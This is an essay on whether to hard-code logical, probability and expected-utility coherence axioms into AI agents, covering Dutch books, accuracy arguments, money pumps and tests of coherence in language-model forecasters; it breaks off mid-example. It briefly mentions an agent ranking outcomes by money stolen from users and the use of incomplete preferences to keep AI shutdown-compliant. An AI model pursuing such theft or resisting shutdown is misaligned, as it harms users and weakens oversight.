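# Hard-coding logical and probabilistic coherence axioms into AI agents

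## What are coherence axioms, and what would it mean to hard-code them?

Coherence axioms are rules that require an agent's beliefs or choices to be consistent with one another. An agent here is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Logic supplies rules about what an agent may accept as true; for example, it must not accept a contradiction. Probability theory supplies rules about how confident it may be; for example, the probabilities it gives an event and its negation must sum to one. Decision theory supplies rules about how it may rank its options; for example, it must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

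The large language models behind most current AI agents have no coherence axioms written into them. They learn from text and feedback, and any coherence in their answers comes from that training. People nevertheless ask them how likely a recession or a natural disaster is, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) points out that users may implicitly trust the answers to come from one coherent picture of the world. Hard-coding the axioms would mean building the agent so that it cannot break them. What that involves depends on the axiom and on where in the system the rule sits.

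### Logical consistency

A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true together. A diary that records its owner as being in Leeds all Tuesday and in Paris that afternoon is inconsistent. In classical logic, the standard system since the late nineteenth century, any conclusion follows from a statement and its negation. This is called the principle of explosion. Suppose a database holds both "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open". The first entry implies that the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese, since an "or" statement needs only one true half. The second entry rules out the half about the shop, so it follows that the moon is made of cheese.

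The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces this argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician, and explains why it troubles computer scientists. Large stores of information often contain contradictions because of typing errors or conflicting sources, and a program that draws classical conclusions from them can return spurious answers to any query. Cleaning the data can't fully solve the problem, because no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood. In paraconsistent logics, explosion fails, so a contradiction doesn't imply every conclusion. Many of these logics still keep "not both A and not-A" as a law.

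Hard-coding logic involves two decisions: whether the agent may ever accept a contradiction, and what it may infer if it accepts one anyway. Enforcing classical inference without being able to enforce consistency arguably makes things worse, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement.

### The probability axioms

Most beliefs come in degrees. A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a statement, from 0 for "certainly false" to 1 for "certainly true". The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms in 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives their elementary form:

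- No credence is negative. Nobody can be minus 10% confident of catching a train.
- A certain truth gets credence 1. That a die will land on some number from one to six is such a truth.
- If two events cannot both happen, the credence that one or the other happens is the sum of their credences. The chance of a 1 or a 2 on a fair die is 1/6 + 1/6.

The rule about negations follows. Rain and no rain can't both happen, and it is certain that one of them will, so their credences must add up to 1.

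Conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

The probability that a die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Since "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", a little rearranging produces Bayes' rule:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

Suppose it rains on one day in five, and dark clouds appear in the morning on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Dark clouds then appear on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 of all days, and the probability of rain given dark clouds is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Someone who sees dark clouds would therefore raise their probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.5.

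Strictly, that last step goes beyond the axioms, which relate credences held at one moment. A separate rule, conditionalization, requires the agent to adopt the conditional credence once the evidence comes in, and it has its own supporting arguments. The axioms also don't supply the starting figure of one day in five. They set values only for certainties and impossibilities, and leave an agent's other initial credences open.

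### The rain bets and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. If its credences set the prices at which it bets, it will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Each price seems fair to the agent because it equals the ticket's expected value under the agent's own credence. But together the tickets cost $1.20 and exactly one will pay out, so whether or not it rains, the agent loses 20 cents to a seller who needs no opinion about the weather.

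A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together are certain to lose the agent money. If the credences had added up to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.4, the other party would have bought the tickets from the agent for 80 cents and been certain to collect $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a Dutch book against an agent that violates any one of the axioms. For instance, an agent with credence 0.9 in something that is certain to be true will sell a ticket for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1 on it.

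The trick also works against credences that break the ratio rule for conditional probability. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay on why a capable agent would use probabilities, gives an example that can be restated in terms of weather. An agent has credence 0.6 in dark clouds, 0.7 in rain given dark clouds, and 0.2 in clouds and rain together, but the rule requires the last to be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The agent buys a $1 ticket on clouds for 60 cents and a $1 ticket on rain for 70 cents, with the second refunded if no clouds appear. It also sells, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if both clouds and rain come. It loses 40 cents if there are no clouds and 10 cents if there are, whether or not it rains. Each credence looks reasonable alone, so this kind of violation is harder to notice than a pair of credences that sums to 1.2.

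The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that credences avoid every Dutch book if and only if they all come from a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem for a finite collection of events. One direction is easy to prove. If the credences come from one distribution, every bet at those prices has an average payoff of zero under it, and so does every combination of bets, which means no combination can lose in every possible outcome.

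The other half of the theorem makes it useful to engineers. If no probability distribution fits the credences, a Dutch book exists, and a linear program, a standard optimisation routine, can find the most profitable one. This test uses only the stated credences and the logical relations between the events, so engineers can run it before any outcome is known.

### The expected-utility axioms

The rules for choice concern preferences over options, including gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four:

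- *Completeness.* Of any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. A traveller who can neither rank Bangkok and Cardiff nor call them exactly equal breaks this axiom.
- *Transitivity.* If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Someone who likes onions on a pizza better than pineapple, and pineapple better than mushrooms, may not like mushrooms better than onions.
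- *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill accept a tiny chance of death for a small gain.
- *Independence.* If B is at least as good as A, it stays so when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third thing. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

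In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent always ranks gambles by expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam's utility is set at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's must be 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size of a thermometer.

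Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage found axioms on preferences alone that imply both a utility function and a probability function, so one set of conditions can cover belief and choice.

Whether completeness constrains an agent's design depends on what "preference" means. If it means only what the agent picks when it has to choose, any agent that always picks something satisfies the axiom automatically. The axiom is a substantive requirement only if preferences are the judgements behind those choices, since an agent may have no such judgement about some pairs of options. Transitivity is more directly linked to behaviour, because an agent with circular preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

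### Four meanings of "hard-coding"

Engineers faced the same design problem well before it arose for language models, in neural networks whose outputs must obey a law of physics or a safety rule. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026) distinguishes methods that use logic as a soft signal in training from methods that guarantee the rule by construction. It notes that most constrained generators rely on penalties, on rejecting bad outputs or on correcting them afterwards. Applied to coherence, "hard-coding" could mean four different things.

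The most thorough way to hard-code coherence is to compute every answer from one explicit distribution. The system keeps a table of all the possible states of affairs (rainy and cold, rainy and warm, dry and cold, dry and warm) with a non-negative number for each, summing to 1. It finds its credence in rain by adding up the rainy entries. By the easy half of de Finetti's theorem, no Dutch book against its answers can exist, whatever numbers the table contains. The counterpart for choice is a single utility function, which gives each option one number. An agent that ranks options by these numbers cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's number would have to be greater than itself. The table guarantees coherence for everything it covers, but a table for 30 yes-or-no questions already needs more than a billion entries.

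A designer can instead leave the network as it is and constrain its output layer, the last stage before an answer. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, illustrate this with a driving system and the rule "if the light is green and the road is clear, move forward". Three yes-or-no variables make eight combinations, and the rule forbids only the one where the light is green, the road is clear and the car doesn't move. If the network gives that combination a probability of 0.2, the layer sets it to zero and divides the other seven probabilities by 0.8 so that they sum to 1. The system therefore can't give the forbidden answer on any input. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, prove a similar guarantee, on all inputs, for a layer that enforces linear rules. That is encouraging for the probability axioms, since "these two credences sum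 to 1" is a linear rule.

The guarantee has two limits. First, it covers only the rule as written, and Bortolotti and colleagues warn that a rule which wrongly excludes a valid answer makes that answer impossible to predict. Second, a layer constrains only the numbers that leave the network together. If one user asks for the probability of rain and another, in a separate session, asks for the probability of no rain, a layer that handles each reply alone can't ensure that the two probabilities sum to one.

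Penalising violations during training is a weaker approach, a soft constraint that doesn't guarantee the finished system will obey the axioms. In the version that Bortolotti and colleagues test as the alternative, the training objective includes the negative logarithm of the probability that the output obeys the rule. A network that assigns probability 0.2 to the forbidden combination incurs a penalty of −ln 0.8, about 0.22, and the penalty falls to zero as that probability does. Andrews proposes the same treatment for credences, with the profit from the best available Dutch book as the penalty. According to *DiffSlack* (2026), success depends on the weight of the penalty, the quality of the optimisation and the coverage of the training data. *Only Project Once* (2026) adds that such methods often fail to satisfy their constraints exactly. That failure matters for an axiom that requires probabilities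 to sum to exactly 1, though a violation that allows a Dutch book worth only a hundredth of a cent does little harm.

The remaining option is to check or repair the answers after the model produces them. A checker can block 0.7 and 0.5, while a repair procedure replaces them with the nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4. (The shift of 0.1 equals the bettor's sure profit per dollar staked in the rain example, and Andrews and Sarkar prove that the two quantities always match.) If the repair runs to completion on every answer the agent gives, the released answers are coherent. The repair does not change the underlying model, though, and *DiffSlack* notes that a mismatch can arise between raw and corrected output, especially when large corrections are frequent. If an agent states the repaired credence of 0.6 but still acts on the raw 0.7, its actions remain incoherent.

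An explicit distribution and a constrained layer guarantee coherence within their scope. Repair guarantees it only for whatever passes through the repair step, and a training penalty doesn't guarantee it at all. Only the explicit distribution makes all the answers an agent could give about the matters the distribution covers coherent with one another.

### Coherent and wrong

An agent with perfectly coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong, so even a perfect guarantee of coherence would provide less than the word "rational" suggests. Suppose it rains on one day in ten in some town, and a forecaster there announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning. The forecasts are coherent, and no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against them. But they are badly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match the observed frequencies, because it rains on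 only 10% of the days given a 90% chance. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Lower scores are better, and this forecaster averages 0.73.

A rival who says 10% for rain and 95% for no rain is incoherent, and loses five cents a day to anyone who sells them both tickets. Yet the rival's rain forecasts still get an average score of 0.09. Some coherent pair of numbers would score better than the rival's pair whether or not it rains, and the accuracy argument for the axioms starts from this fact. But most coherent pairs would score far worse. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is perfectly coherent, yet certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

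The expected-utility axioms also place few limits on an agent's goals. An agent that ranks outcomes by how much money it has stolen from its users can compare any two thefts, have no circular preferences, weigh its risks by well-calibrated probabilities and break no axiom in this section. Andrews, who wants developers to train models towards coherence, concedes that a model that satisfies every axiom acts on some prior and some utility function, "but both could be terrible".

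## Must a rational agent obey the axioms?

A coherent agent can still have inaccurate beliefs and bad goals, so a case for coherence has to show that incoherence is itself harmful. Philosophers have mostly tried to show that an agent that breaks the axioms is irrational. Writers on AI have used the same arguments to predict that highly capable systems will obey the axioms whether or not anyone builds them in. But an engineer deciding whether to hard-code an axiom needs to know what an agent loses by breaking it and whether a different safeguard would prevent the loss. The arguments are strong for the probability axioms and the ban on circular preferences, but much weaker for completeness.

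### The Dutch book argument

The rain bets become an argument against incoherent credences once someone adds premises about what the bets reveal:

1. An agent with credence p in a statement regards p dollars as a fair price, whether it is buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true.
2. If its credences break a probability axiom, there is a set of tickets, each at a price the agent regards as fair, on which it is certain to lose.
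3. An agent that regards every part of a certain loss as fair is irrational.

Therefore, a rational agent's credences obey the probability axioms.

De Finetti's theorem shows that an agent whose betting prices violate the probability axioms can be sold a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But an agent's credences don't commit it to betting at the matching prices. It may dislike gambling, or suspect a trick when a stranger offers tickets on both rain and no rain. Or, having bought one ticket, it may notice that buying the other would guarantee a loss. In each case the agent avoids the certain loss even though its credences are incoherent.

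Defenders of the Dutch book argument answer that the bets only reveal a fault the agent has whether or not anyone bets with it. The agent values the same two tickets less as a package than separately. This is a good answer, but it assumes that a pair of bets is worth the sum of what each is worth alone, which is close to the additivity the argument was meant to establish.

An agent that is free to decline bets can also set different prices for buying and selling. Suppose it will buy the rain ticket for up to 50 cents but won't sell it for less than 70, and will buy the no-rain ticket for up to 30 cents but won't sell it for less than 50. If it buys both tickets, it spends at most 80 cents and collects $1. If it sells both, it receives at least $1.20 and pays out $1. Nobody can build a Dutch book against this agent, yet it has no single credence in rain. Avoiding certain loss therefore doesn't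 force an agent to have one exact credence for every event unless we also assume that it buys and sells at the same price.

The argument therefore supports hard-coding most strongly in systems whose users act on the single numbers they output. A firm that uses an incoherent model to set its prices can lose money on every pair of tickets it trades.

### The accuracy argument

Many forecasting systems never bet, but an argument the philosopher James Joyce offered in 1998 covers them too, because it concerns only how close credences are to the truth. For the agent with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, we can measure this closeness by adding the squared errors of the two credences.

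| Credence in rain, no rain | Total squared error if it rains | Total squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Moving from credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the error by 0.02 whether or not it rains. On a graph with credence in rain on the horizontal axis and credence in no rain on the vertical axis, the coherent pairs form a diagonal from (1, 0), which represents rain, to (0, 1), which represents no rain. The point on this diagonal nearest to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.7, 0.5) to either end exceeds the squared distance from (0.6, 0.4) to that end by the squared distance between the two points, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

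Predd and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that the result doesn't depend on squared error. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score only when they announce exactly what they believe. Squared error is proper because someone with credence 0.6 in rain who announces x expects a squared error of 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x², which is smallest when x is 0.6. For every proper rule the paper considers, each incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible outcome. No coherent forecast has an alternative that does at least as well in every outcome and better in some. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, so the same move from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 cuts the total penalty from 1.05 to 1.02 if it rains and from 1.90 to 1.83 if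 it doesn't.

Predd and colleagues assumed that a forecast's total score is the sum of its scores on the separate events. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends their result to scoring rules that meet much weaker conditions, so the result now depends little on that assumption.

The argument still depends heavily on the penalty being "proper". If the penalty is the plain gap between credence and truth, without the squaring, then credences of 0.7 and 0.5 receive a total penalty of 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it stays dry. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 receive the same penalties, so incoherence does no harm. The usual objection to this rule is that it rewards exaggeration, since someone 60% confident of rain would do best to announce 100%. A sceptic can reply that this objection already assumes coherent credences are the ones worth reporting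 honestly. But I find it hard to see who would want to grade a forecasting system by a rule that rewards overconfident reports, so the sceptic's point matters more to philosophers than to engineers.

The theorem doesn't determine which coherent forecast to adopt. If a good weather model supports the 0.7, the sensible correction is 0.7 and 0.3, which is more accurate if it rains but less accurate if it stays dry. A repair procedure given only the two numbers can't take the model's support into account. Moving to the nearest coherent pair is cautious, since it never increases the total squared error, but it may discard information about which number was better founded.

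### What Cox, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The physicist Richard Cox took another route to the probability axioms in 1946. He assumed that a single number measures how plausible a statement is, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. With some technical conditions, any such system of numbers can be rescaled into probabilities. So a designer who already wants to represent uncertainty with single numbers has no alternative that is essentially different from probability. But Cox's theorem doesn't show that an agent loses anything by rejecting his assumptions, as the agent with separate buying and selling prices does.

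Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has the same conditional form. If an agent's preferences among gambles on ten outcomes satisfy the four axioms, ten utilities are enough to reproduce all of those preferences, even though there are infinitely many gambles. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, describes the theorem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* as guidance for someone who already has probabilistic beliefs and a complete, consistent ordering of outcomes. The theorem involves no trades, losses or exploiters, and it doesn't show that the agent contains a utility function or calculates with one. Showing that an agent should satisfy the four axioms requires a separate argument, usually the money pump.

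### A money pump for circular preferences

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to justify all four axioms this way in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In his opening example, set in 1955, a professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the better title outweighs $500. But the professor prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because $1,000 outweighs the difference in title. The dean offers the full professorship, then charges $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and another $20 to swap that for the full professorship. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

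A professor who knows the whole series of swaps in advance can avoid this loss. They would accept the last swap if they reached it, so accepting the second would lead back to the original contract with $60 gone. They prefer the assistant post to that outcome, so they stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for a post they prefer to the original contract.

Gustafsson therefore reorders the offers so that foresight, which defeated the first scheme, leads the professor to pay. The dean now begins by asking for $20, in exchange for which the professor keeps the full professorship and gets no further offers. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer a free swap to the associate post, and if they refuse that too, a free swap to the assistant post. The professor would accept the last offer, since they prefer the assistant post to the full one. Foreseeing this, they would accept the middle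 offer, since they prefer the associate post to the assistant one. Refusing to pay would thus make them an associate professor, and they would rather be a full professor with $20 less. So they pay, although they could have kept the same post for nothing by refusing all three offers.

The argument assumes that the professor chooses at each point by comparing only the options still available. A resolute professor could instead plan at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Gustafsson objects that this professor would have to turn down the assistant post at the end, despite preferring it, merely because of an earlier plan. Whether or not that objection holds for people, an engineer can build a machine that keeps to its plans. The machine would still need a rule for choosing among plans when every plan is worse than some other, which is the original problem with circular preferences.

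Gustafsson also holds that it doesn't matter how unlikely the scheme is, because preferences that would force a loss in even one possible situation are irrational. An engineer should care how likely it is, but ranking options by a single score already rules out cyclic preferences, so the protection takes little extra work wherever the agent can score its options.

### A weaker pump for incomplete preferences

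Completeness is a harder case. The traveller who can't rank Bangkok and Cardiff might be indifferent between them, which we can test by taking $10 away from the Bangkok trip. An indifferent traveller would now choose Cardiff, but one with a gap in their preferences still couldn't say which is better, even though they prefer the original Bangkok trip to the one with $10 less.

Suppose the traveller with the gap holds a ticket to Bangkok. A dealer offers a ticket to Cardiff in exchange, and since the traveller doesn't prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, they may accept. The dealer then offers the Bangkok ticket back for the Cardiff ticket plus $10, and again they may accept. They would then have the ticket they started with and $10 less. But their preferences didn't require them to make either swap, whereas the professor's preferences required him to pay. The traveller could just as easily stop after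 the first swap, and the dealer would make no profit.

An agent can prevent the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. A traveller who has given up Bangkok would then refuse Bangkok with $10 less. Refusing doesn't conflict with their preferences, because they had none between that trip and Cardiff, but it does require them to remember what they gave up.

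*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this idea into a formal rule. At each choice, the agent considers the plans its preferences allow and picks any that was not clearly worse than another of them at an earlier point. The rule works only as a tie-breaker, so it never makes the agent act against its preferences. Petersen proved that agents never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain if they follow the rule and their strict preferences form no cycles. The result extends to choices under uncertainty. Petersen was defending the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems willing to shut down. Critics had said that such preferences lead agents into self-defeating choices.

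Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump that does force the agent to pay, provided the agent is cautious about its own later choices. The dealer first offers to go away for $10. If the traveller keeps refusing, the dealer offers to go away for $20, then offers Cardiff in exchange for Bangkok, and finally Cardiff with $10 less. The traveller might accept the last offer, since they have no preference between Bangkok and Cardiff with $10 less. To avoid that risk, they would accept Cardiff at the third offer. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to Cardiff, while accepting it leaves them with Bangkok and $20 less. They have no preference between these either, so they might pay the $20. The cautious traveller pays $10 at the start to avoid that risk.

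The blocking policy defeats this scheme too. A traveller who has turned down Cardiff won't later accept Cardiff with $10 less, and one who has refused to pay $10 won't pay $20, so there is no later loss to pay to avoid. Gustafsson asks what would be irrational about abandoning such a policy, since by the last offer the full Cardiff trip is gone and the traveller doesn't prefer Bangkok to the poorer Cardiff trip. That may be a fair question to ask about a person, but a designer only needs the agent to follow the policy, whether or not rationality requires it, and can write it into the program.

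One worry is that the policy fills the gaps in the agent's preferences that it was meant to protect. After swapping Bangkok for Cardiff, the traveller behaves as if they preferred Cardiff to Bangkok with $10 less. Petersen compares them to a mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could have gone either way at the start. The agent can fill some gaps when it meets options it had never considered. But Petersen proved that, in certain cases without chance events, some sets of options remain unranked however many choices the agent faces.

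An agent with a memory and a tie-breaking rule can avoid being money-pumped even if its preferences are incomplete. Hard-coding completeness is therefore unnecessary for preventing that loss.

### Independence and continuity

The money pump for independence also depends on how the agent plans. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, but prefers a coin toss between coffee and water to a coin toss between tea and water. It holds the coffee-or-water gamble, and a dealer offers to lock that gamble in for a penny. If the agent declines and the coin comes up coffee, the dealer will offer to swap the coffee for tea. The agent knows it would accept, so declining would in effect give it the tea-or-water gamble, which it likes less. It therefore pays the penny, although it could have kept its gamble for free by refusing both offers. An agent that can commit to refusing the tea can keep its gamble without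 paying. This way out matters because many people stand by choices that break independence, even on reflection, such as those studied by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg.

For continuity, Gustafsson claims only something close to a money pump. Someone might like two candy bars better than one but refuse to accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second. They will pay the same fixed amount to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death as to remove a one-in-a-million risk. That looks extravagant, but the money does buy them a lower risk, so the loss isn't certain. An agent designed to treat some harm as unacceptable at any probability violates continuity, and no money pump shows that this design is a mistake.

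Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, for continuity and for the form of independence that expected-utility theory needs all assume complete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore escapes these arguments as well as the one for completeness, though the money-pump argument against circular strict preferences still applies to it.

### Will capable agents become coherent anyway?

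Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, used these arguments to predict that advanced agents should look coherent to humans, in the sense that humans won't be able to identify any large violation in advance. According to Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, incoherence shows up as behaviour that is plainly worse than some available alternative, such as spending $150 on taxis to travel in a circle. Strong optimisation tends to remove such behaviour whenever a better alternative takes little computation to find. Training penalises it, programmers correct it, and an agent able to modify itself may correct it too.

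None of the theorems usually cited for the argument shows that every agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will do something self-defeating. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to utilities and don't concern losses. The Dutch book theorem does concern losses, but it constrains credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, shows that the policies which no other policy beats in every respect are those that maximise expected utility under some probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pump arguments reach the general claim only by adding disputable assumptions. An agent with incomplete preferences that follows the blocking policy is a counterexample to that claim, because no utility function represents its preferences and it still avoids every self-defeating series of trades.

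Shah's deeper objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the floor can be described as giving utility 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. If outcomes are entire histories of the universe, Shah is right that we can predict almost nothing about an agent's behaviour from the theorem. The professor who went round in a circle, for example, may have wanted to hold each post for a minute, in which case going round in a circle maximised utility.

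Gustafsson blocks such excuses by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That seems right, but it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the axioms don't supply. Anyone who hard-codes transitivity has to make the same judgement. A program that checks for cycles needs a criterion for when two options are the same. If it counts "Bangkok on Monday" and "Bangkok on Tuesday" as different, an agent can keep swapping Bangkok for other options and returning to it each day without violating transitivity.

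*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but objects that it misses a connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals. Grace (2021) tries to supply that connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that gives the user nothing the $5 one didn't. Although some strange utility function would make this sequence ideal, an assistant that actually wants a good membership and more money, but weighs them differently from one choice to the next, has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor has an advantage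 over it.

Grace accepts that the twitching robot can be coherent, but argues that an agent that resolves conflicts between its ordinary wants is more likely to become a less wasteful version of itself than an agent that wants to twitch. Her reply implies that a hard-coded coherence check can't rely on outward behaviour alone and needs access to whatever functions as preferences inside the system, if anything does.

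Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to deserve attention, and the agent must see the loss as a reason to change. Exploiters may rarely cause a large enough loss. To money-pump an agent, they must know its preferences and control the things it wants, and someone with that much access could often exploit it just by lying. Company boards survive even though their majority votes can produce cyclic preferences. If three directors rank expansion, dividends and debt repayment in the orders E-D-R, D-R-E and R-E-D, the board prefers expansion to dividends, dividends to repayment, and repayment to expansion, each by two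 votes to one.

An incoherent agent can also waste resources when nobody is exploiting it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down dialysis machines that would save three people for $100,000 each, the same money could have saved more lives. An administrator who wastes nothing will choose as if there were a single price per life, except when an option is too large for the budget. An agent that makes thousands of decisions from one budget therefore has something to gain from coherence even if everyone it deals with is honest.

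Training should put the most pressure on inconsistencies that are frequent and harmful. Hard-coding adds most where losses are rare but severe, because training may never encounter them. Arbital's prediction has an exception for inconsistencies that do the agent no damage, since removing them would not improve its performance. Gaps in preferences, combined with the blocking policy, seem to fit that exception. A designer who wants to keep these gaps would still have to make sure that training doesn't fill them for some other reason, and that the agent doesn't fill them itself.

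## How is coherence measured, and how coherent are current models?

Training may reduce the inconsistencies that hurt a model's performance, but researchers have to measure how many remain. They can do this without knowing the right answers to the questions they ask. Tests so far show that current models routinely violate the probability axioms. The best models are off by less than two percentage points on average and the worst by twenty or more, though each model's figure depends heavily on how the questions are presented.

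### Arbitrage profit

De Finetti's theorem lets a tester check an agent's coherence by searching for bets that guarantee the agent a loss. The tester lists some events and works out the finest outcomes they distinguish. Suppose the events concern tomorrow's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations, which reflect the typical size of the stock's daily moves. If every event is built from the ranges "below −1", "−1 to 0", "0 to 1" and "1 or above", those four ranges are the finest outcomes. The event "between −1 and 1" contains two of them.

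A bettor then chooses a stake b for each event, with a negative stake for a bet against it. A stake of b on an event with credence p costs b × p and pays b if the event happens. In outcome j, the bettor's total profit is

Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ),

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i contains outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The linear program looks for the stakes that make the worst of these profits as large as possible, on the condition that the sizes of the stakes add up to no more than 1. The answer is the arbitrage profit, and it is zero exactly when the credences are coherent.

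In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a real model assigned probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The probabilities of the two narrow ranges add up to only 0.7833, so the wide range is overpriced relative to them. A bettor can buy a third of a $1 ticket on each narrow range for a total of 26.11 cents and sell a third of a $1 ticket on the wide range for 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel if the return lands in either narrow range, and no ticket pays if it lands elsewhere, so the bettor always keeps 1.11 cents per dollar staked, an arbitrage profit of 0.0111.

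As with the rain bets, this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Raising the credence in each narrow range by 0.0111 and lowering the credence in the wide one by 0.0111 makes the three agree, and no smaller adjustment would. The profit and the distance match because coherent prices offer no sure profit, so a bettor can gain for certain only from the differences between the stated prices and coherent ones. With a dollar of total stakes, that gain can't exceed the largest difference. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-sided optimisation, shows that the best set of bets reaches this limit. An arbitrage profit of 0.01 means that some coherent set of credences is within one percentage point of every answer, and none is closer.

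The program checks everything the probability axioms imply about the listed events, but it doesn't check events left off the list. Adding events can raise the profit but never lower it. It also multiplies the number of possible outcomes. Four ranges on each of four days already make 256 outcomes, and this growth is one reason nobody can check all of an agent's beliefs this way.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) is more selective and tests ten separate rules, such as the negation rule and the ratio rule for conditional probability. Its score is also based on a bettor's guaranteed profit, but in a market whose prices move logarithmically, which makes it stricter near 0 and 1. For example, a model might give a statement and its negation credences of 0.5 and 0.6, and give another such pair 0.89 and 0.01. Both totals are off from 1 by 0.1,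 and both pairs have an arbitrage profit of 0.05, but the logarithmic score is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. This extra strictness seems right for rare disasters, where the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance matters more than the difference between 40% and 50%.

However, a forecaster can pass the tests for some rules while violating others. One that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on negation and paraphrase but violates the ratio rule, which requires its credence in a conjunction to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

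### Testing choices

A test of preferences can use purchases instead of stated numbers. Suppose an agent has $12 a week to spend on tea and coffee. In the first week tea costs $1 a packet and coffee $2, and the agent buys two packets of tea and five of coffee. In the second week tea costs $2 and coffee $1, and it buys five of tea and two of coffee. The agent could have bought the tea-heavy basket for $9 in the first week, so its choice that week suggests it prefers the coffee-heavy one. But in the second week it could have bought the coffee-heavy basket for $9, and its choice of the tea-heavy one suggests the opposite preference.

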